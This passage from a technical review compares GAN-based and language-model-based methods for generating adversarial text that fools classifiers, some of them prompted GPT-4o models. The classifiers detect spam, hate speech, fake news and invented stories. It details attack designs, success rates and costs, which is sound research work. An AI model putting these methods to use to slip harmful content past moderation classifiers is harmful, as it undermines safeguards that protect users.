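| TextFooler | 24.1% | 27.9% | 30.3% | 51% |
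| CT-GAN | 26.8% | 29.5% | 29.5% | not reported |
| Direct imitation | 48.2% | 39.1% | 40.2% | 39% |
| ICE | 50.1% | 43.4% | 39.9% | 78% |

Guessing among three labels would be right about a third of the time. Without generated data, the classifier scored below that on rounds 2 and 3, because people had written those hypotheses to fool similar models. Both imitation methods raised its scores there above a third. CT-GAN made the classifier worse on rounds 1 and 2 and had no real effect on round 3. Without a validity figure for CT-GAN's sentences, it's unclear whether they had wrong labels or were just poor training data.

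The researchers themselves judged the labels of 100 sentences from each method. Direct imitation had more wrong labels than TextFooler, but its sentences were much better training data. Sinha and colleagues call this surprising and say more work is needed to explain it. So the share of correct labels is a poor guide to which method will produce the best training data, though test sets still need correct labels.

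They also tested the sentences as attacks, counting only those with correct labels. The original BERT classifier misclassified 96% of TextFooler's sentences, 78% of ICE's and 76% of those from direct imitation.

On hate speech, ICE's gains on future attacks were small. It raised AUC, the probability that a hateful comment gets a higher score than a harmless one, from 0.78 to 0.80 on one later round and from 0.77 to 0.79 on the next. These differences were about as large as the standard errors. Direct imitation slightly lowered AUC in both rounds.

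Sinha and colleagues then varied the number of human attacks used to train the direct-imitation generator, producing 10,000 sentences from it each time. With 500 attacks, the classifier's accuracy was 30.8% on round 2, lower than with no generated sentences. With 1,024, it was 36.5% on round 2 and 36.1% on round 3, both higher than with no generated sentences. But the classifier had already trained on all 16,900 human attacks, so the experiment shows how many examples the generator needs, not what a developer with only 1,024 known attacks could achieve. The researchers didn't measure validity at each size.

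None of the experiments discussed here varies the number of task labels and also measures whether the resulting attacks are valid, so they don't test the claim that controllable attributes make attacks more practical when labels are scarce. One could test it by keeping CAT-Gen's category data fixed and giving it 100, 500 or 5,000 sentiment labels. If people labelled 300 rewrites at each size, the margin of error for each validity rate would be at most about six percentage points.

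## Do pretrained language models remove the need for a GAN?

T5 could already write English before Sinha and colleagues trained it to imitate attacks. A GAN trained from scratch has to learn both the language and the task from the same small collection of text, such as Ren and colleagues' film reviews. A pretrained language model has learned from far more text on far more subjects, so it can write fluent sentences about subjects that the attacker's data doesn't cover.

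Larger pretrained models also follow instructions, so an attacker can put the whole original in the prompt and ask for a version with the same meaning. In the GAN attacks, by contrast, the discriminators never receive the original. But the pretrained model may still drop a detail or soften a complaint, so the attack needs a separate check on the output, just as a GAN attack does.

### Steering a model word by word

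Steering changes the probabilities a language model uses to choose each next word. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri et al., 2020) does this with a small classifier. Before each word, the method uses the classifier's gradient to adjust the language model's internal state so that the text moves towards a chosen property, such as a positive tone. The language model's weights stay fixed, so only the classifier needs training.

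*Q-FAKER* (Na, Choi and Lee, 2025) turned this into an attack. Its small classifier, a single layer on top of the language model GPT-2, is trained on the same task as the target model but with a different dataset, such as another collection of spam. The program copies the first half of the original text and has GPT-2 write the rest, steering it towards words that make the small classifier wrong. The attack never queries the target model, and it works only if the two classifiers share weaknesses.

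Each new word comes from a blend of two sets of probabilities:

$$p_{\text{blend}}(w) \propto p(w)^{1-\lambda}\; \tilde p(w)^{\lambda}$$

Here $p$ is GPT-2's ordinary probability for the word $w$, and $\tilde p$ is the steered one. The blend includes the ordinary probabilities to keep the text fluent, but Na and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.97, which gives those probabilities little influence. If one word is fifty times less likely than another under ordinary GPT-2, that difference reduces its odds in the blend by a factor of only 1.12. The fluency must come mainly from GPT-2 itself and from keeping the adjustments small.

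Na and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, they are the first to use controlled generation for adversarial examples. However, CAT-Gen did so five years earlier by changing the product category, and Iyyer and colleagues published an attack using "syntactically controlled paraphrase networks" in 2018. Steering with a small classifier wasn't new in this field either, since the ICE method of Sinha and colleagues also adjusts the generator before each word. Q-faker steers away from the correct label, whereas ICE steers towards it. Steering away is riskier because the simplest way to stop a classifier from labelling a comment toxic is to generate a harmless comment.

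### What Q-faker keeps of the original

As published, the algorithm gives GPT-2 only the half of the text that it copies. GPT-2 therefore can't preserve the meaning of the other half, except where the copied half makes it easy to guess. In this respect the algorithm is worse than the GAN attack of Zhao and colleagues, which at least starts from a code for the whole sentence.

Na and colleagues measured similarity with a sentence encoder. The table compares Q-faker with PWWS, which swaps words for synonyms, and BERT-Attack, which uses BERT to propose replacements.

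| Dataset | Average length | PWWS | BERT-Attack | Q-faker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon-LB (disinformation) | 100 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| CGFake (disinformation) | 67 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Jigsaw (toxic comments) | 58 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| HSOL (hate speech) | 14 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.53 |

The paper's main text gives only the Amazon-LB scores, where Q-faker comes close to BERT-Attack. On the other three datasets, reported in the appendix, it is far behind both. Half of each output is copied from the original, so similarity scores near 0.55 suggest that the other half often departs from the original's meaning. Keeping less than half of the original raised the attack success rate on Jigsaw but sharply lowered similarity, the same trade-off that the GAN attacks face.

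The pretrained model clearly helps with fluency. On Amazon-LB, Q-faker's text had a perplexity of 26, compared with 194 for PWWS and 1,281 for BERT-Attack, and it contained slightly fewer grammatical errors than the originals.

The human ratings are more favourable than the encoder's similarity scores. Four people read 50 pairs of texts from each of two datasets and rated the preservation of meaning at 3.84 and 3.82 out of 5. They gave the right label to 84% of the originals and 82% of the rewrites in one dataset, and to 97% and 94% in the other, so the steering seems to have changed few labels. But the second dataset was either hate speech or spam (the paper's text and table differ), so people rated at most one of the three datasets with low similarity. They also rated no other attack. To compare attacks, Na and colleagues used a language model as the judge. Its choices on meaning were nearly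 even over 166 texts, with 84 for Q-faker's version and 82 for BERT-Attack's.

### Asking a model to rewrite

Prompting describes the task in words instead of adjusting the model's probabilities. *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) uses it to attack classifiers that are themselves prompted language models. In the paper's main method, DyDec, one model explains the target's answer, writes instructions for a rewrite, carries them out, and scores the result from 1 to 10 for similarity to the original. If the target's answer hasn't changed or the score is too low, the program tries again, up to eight times.

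The table gives results with GPT-4o as both attacker and target. About 100 texts from each dataset went into the experiment.

| Dataset | Attack success rate | Similarity, scored by GPT-4o | Similarity, scored by a sentence encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 51.5% | 7.7 out of 10 | 0.50 |
| Hateful or offensive tweets | 96.8% | 8.6 out of 10 | 0.52 |
| Toxic comments | 75.0% | 7.6 out of 10 | 0.46 |
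| False political claims | 65.5% | 8.3 out of 10 | 0.65 |

The two similarity measures give quite different results. Sultana and colleagues reject the encoder because it gives 0.82 to a pair of sentences in which a project was "a complete success" and "a complete failure", while GPT-4o gives that pair the lowest possible score. This is a good reason to distrust the encoder, but it doesn't show that the language model is a reliable judge. When the researchers used Llama 3 for every step in a simpler version of the attack, it rated many outputs as highly similar to the original even though they were only short fragments of it.

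The tweets had both the highest success rate and the highest similarity score from GPT-4o, and the printed example suggests why. The original rates a woman out of ten and uses a sexist insult. The rewrite keeps the rating but calls her "this person" instead. Most of the content survives, so the similarity score is high. But the insult was much of what made the tweet offensive, so a classifier that labels the rewrite harmless may well be right. The automatically written instruction had asked for a "respectful and non-objectifying" version. In another example, the false claim that a congressman was "responsible for" a government loan guarantee became the claim that he "supported" it, which could be true.

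Sultana and colleagues acknowledge that their rewrites of hateful and toxic texts were less aggressive, and that the attack sometimes added fictional scenarios to fake news while still getting high similarity scores. They found this by reading the outputs and don't report how often it happened. Without human labels, the success rates can't be treated as rates of real errors. A prompted model can change a text's correct label while keeping most of its content. Zhao and colleagues' sentence about winning a race had the opposite fault, since it kept the correct label but lost the original content.

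The difficulty is smaller when rewriting can't change the correct answer. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) attacked a classifier that sorts personal stories into true and invented ones. Rewording a story doesn't change whether the event happened. The researchers had people and the language model Llama 3.3 rewrite stories to try to change the classifier's answer, with up to ten attempts each.

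A separate group of 349 people judged whether each story followed realistically from a three-sentence summary of the original. Llama's rewrites did as well as the originals, so the researchers kept all 278. They discarded 70 of the 293 human rewrites because these followed less well. This is the best evidence here that a prompted model can keep the content, but the test is lenient because a rewrite could lose many details and still fit the summary.

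Llama's attacks made invented stories pass as true in 90.6% of cases, but made true stories pass as invented in only 4.2%. People succeeded about 52% of the time in both directions. Pfründer and colleagues suggest that training language models to be helpful and honest may partly explain the gap. They tested one target and gave Llama no worked examples, so another model or prompt might do better.

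### How much of the success is style

The researchers also asked Llama to paraphrase the stories without mentioning deception. On the first attempt, this made 35.4% of the invented stories pass as true, compared with 53.8% when the prompt asked Llama to make them pass. About two thirds of the first-attempt successes could therefore come from the way Llama writes. *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering* (2025) likewise found that paraphrasing by language models tends to make fake news detectors less accurate. Many of those paraphrases changed the sentiment of the text while still scoring high on an automatic measure of similarity. A change in sentiment matters little when testing a fake news detector, but it would invalidate a test of a sentiment classifier.

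Llama's rewrites were also harder to read, requiring seven to nine more years of schooling than the originals by a standard readability formula, compared with two to four more for the human rewrites. *CAMOUFLAGE* (2025) also reports rewrites that were harder to read than the originals, in an attack on fact-checking systems. One language model rewrites a claim, and after each failure another improves the instructions, using only the system's answer of "true" or "false". The attack succeeded in 46.9% of cases on average over four systems, compared with at most 26.6% for earlier methods, and the paper reports that human readers confirmed that the rewrites kept the original meaning. Simplifying the rewritten claims before the check made the attack up to 65% less effective.

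A developer can still learn from this, since users will send a classifier text that a language model has polished. But the examples share a style that has nothing to do with their content, and a classifier trained on them may learn to recognise that style. The same doubt applies to CAT-Gen's gain from retraining.

### Attacks that only sound similar

Some recent attacks that mention language models don't use them to generate text. *Adversarial Text Generation with Dynamic Contextual Perturbation* (Waghela, Sen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that alters words, phrases and whole sentences with the help of pretrained models. But the implementation in the paper is a word-substitution attack, in which BERT finds the words that matter most to the classifier and the program replaces them with synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database.

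Waghela and colleagues' method scores well on the usual automatic measures. On film reviews, it lowered a classifier's accuracy from 90.9% to 7.4% while changing 2.7% of the words. Its average similarity was between 0.93 and 0.96 on four datasets, compared with 0.63 to 0.86 for BERT-Attack. However, Waghela and colleagues report no human ratings and give no results for the readability score they list among their measures.

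GAversary, the attack in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, uses a pretrained language model only as a target. It is a genetic algorithm like Alzantot and colleagues', but it uses word vectors to pick replacements that suit the four words on either side. On short film reviews, it cut BERT's accuracy from 84.2% to 19.5%, while BAE cut it only to 36.5%. GAversary changed about 21% of the words, compared with 14% for BAE. One of its outputs turns "a powerful, naturally dramatic piece" into "a emphatic, naturally whopping piece". The paper notes that the attacks it tested also swap proper nouns, such as Melbourne for another Australian city, which changes the facts. GAversary appeared in June 2026, so language models haven't displaced the older methods, whose outputs stay close to the original by design.

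### The missing comparison

None of the five attacks in the table competes with a GAN on the same data.

| Attack | What produces the new text | Compared with | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-faker | GPT-2, steered | word and character changes, a fine-tuned language model | meaning and label |
| DyDec | GPT-4o or Llama 3, prompted | two attacks that also target prompted models | none |
| Pfründer and colleagues | Llama 3.3, prompted | human attackers | meaning |
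| Dynamic Contextual Perturbation | synonyms from a dictionary | PWWS, BERT-Attack | none |
| GAversary | words chosen by their vectors | BAE and another word-substitution attack | none |

CT-GAT, the fine-tuned model in Q-faker's comparison, is a version of the pretrained model BART trained on 1.5 million adversarial examples made by other attacks. Despite its confusing name, it isn't a GAN. The GAversary paper suggests that genetic algorithms could be faster than GANs, but doesn't test this.

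Sinha and colleagues' test of T5 and CT-GAN as sources of training data still comes closest to a direct comparison. It compares two complete systems, so it can't separate the effect of pretraining from that of the training method. To compare the attacks themselves, researchers could run a GAN and a prompted model on the same few hundred reviews and have people judge the label and the content without knowing which system wrote each text.

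Researchers may still be publishing new GAN attacks on text. The attacks from 2025 and 2026 described here don't use GANs, but they are too few to show that the work has stopped. Attacks that add comments to news articles, for example, moved from GAN-style training in *MALCOM* to large language models in *CogniDir*.

### What a GAN can still offer

A trained GAN generates text very quickly. At the speed reported by Ren and colleagues, 100,000 texts take less than half an hour, plus about an hour of training. DyDec cost about $0.07 per text on GPT-4o, or $7,000 for 100,000, and its simpler version cost $0.015 per text, or $1,500. On Llama 3, DyDec used about seven minutes of GPU time per text. These prices include checks and repeated attempts, whereas the GAN's texts are unchecked and about a quarter have the wrong label. If a person needs ten seconds to check each label, checking 100,000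 texts takes nearly 280 hours, far longer than the GAN takes to generate them.

The saving therefore matters mainly when nobody checks the output, as with extra training data. Even then, the GAN's main competitor is a small pretrained model. A fine-tuned T5 can write an example in one pass instead of through several prompts, and Q-faker trains only about a thousand parameters. Na and colleagues don't report a running time to compare with the GAN's, and steering is slower than ordinary text generation because each adjustment takes ten gradient steps.

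The latent space is a more distinctive advantage, because Zhao and colleagues used distances in it to rank target models. A prompted model has no such measure. Sultana and colleagues can adjust the minimum similarity score, but this gives only crude control. Raising the threshold from 5 to 7 reduced Llama's success on spam messages from 62.9% to 40.6%, while GPT-4o's success on hateful tweets rose slightly.

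Steering searches a continuous space by moving GPT-2's internal state along a gradient. But that state changes with every word, so no single point represents the whole sentence. A GAN's latent space does have such a point, which is an advantage in principle, but it helps little as long as neighbouring points decode to unrelated sentences, as they did in ARAE's latent space.

Independence from a large model has some practical value. A company may not want to send customers' messages to an outside service, and a service can change its model between two runs of an experiment. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, solves both problems, and Pfründer and colleagues chose Llama partly because such models make results easier to reproduce. But an open-weight model can still bias the text it rewrites. Llama made stories sound more true even when it was supposed to do the opposite,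 and Sultana and colleagues note that ordinary paraphrasing by language models often neutralises hateful text. A GAN trained on hateful comments should not have this bias, but neither should GPT-2, which was never trained to avoid such text. The bias is therefore a reason to avoid some language models, but not to train a model from scratch.

A GAN also needs enough text of the right kind. With 200 reviews, FA-GAN's sentences helped a classifier barely more than simple word edits did. Pretraining could ease that shortage, and a GAN can use it too, as Scialom and colleagues did when they started from T5. Their design would need an added training term for the target model before it could serve as an attack.
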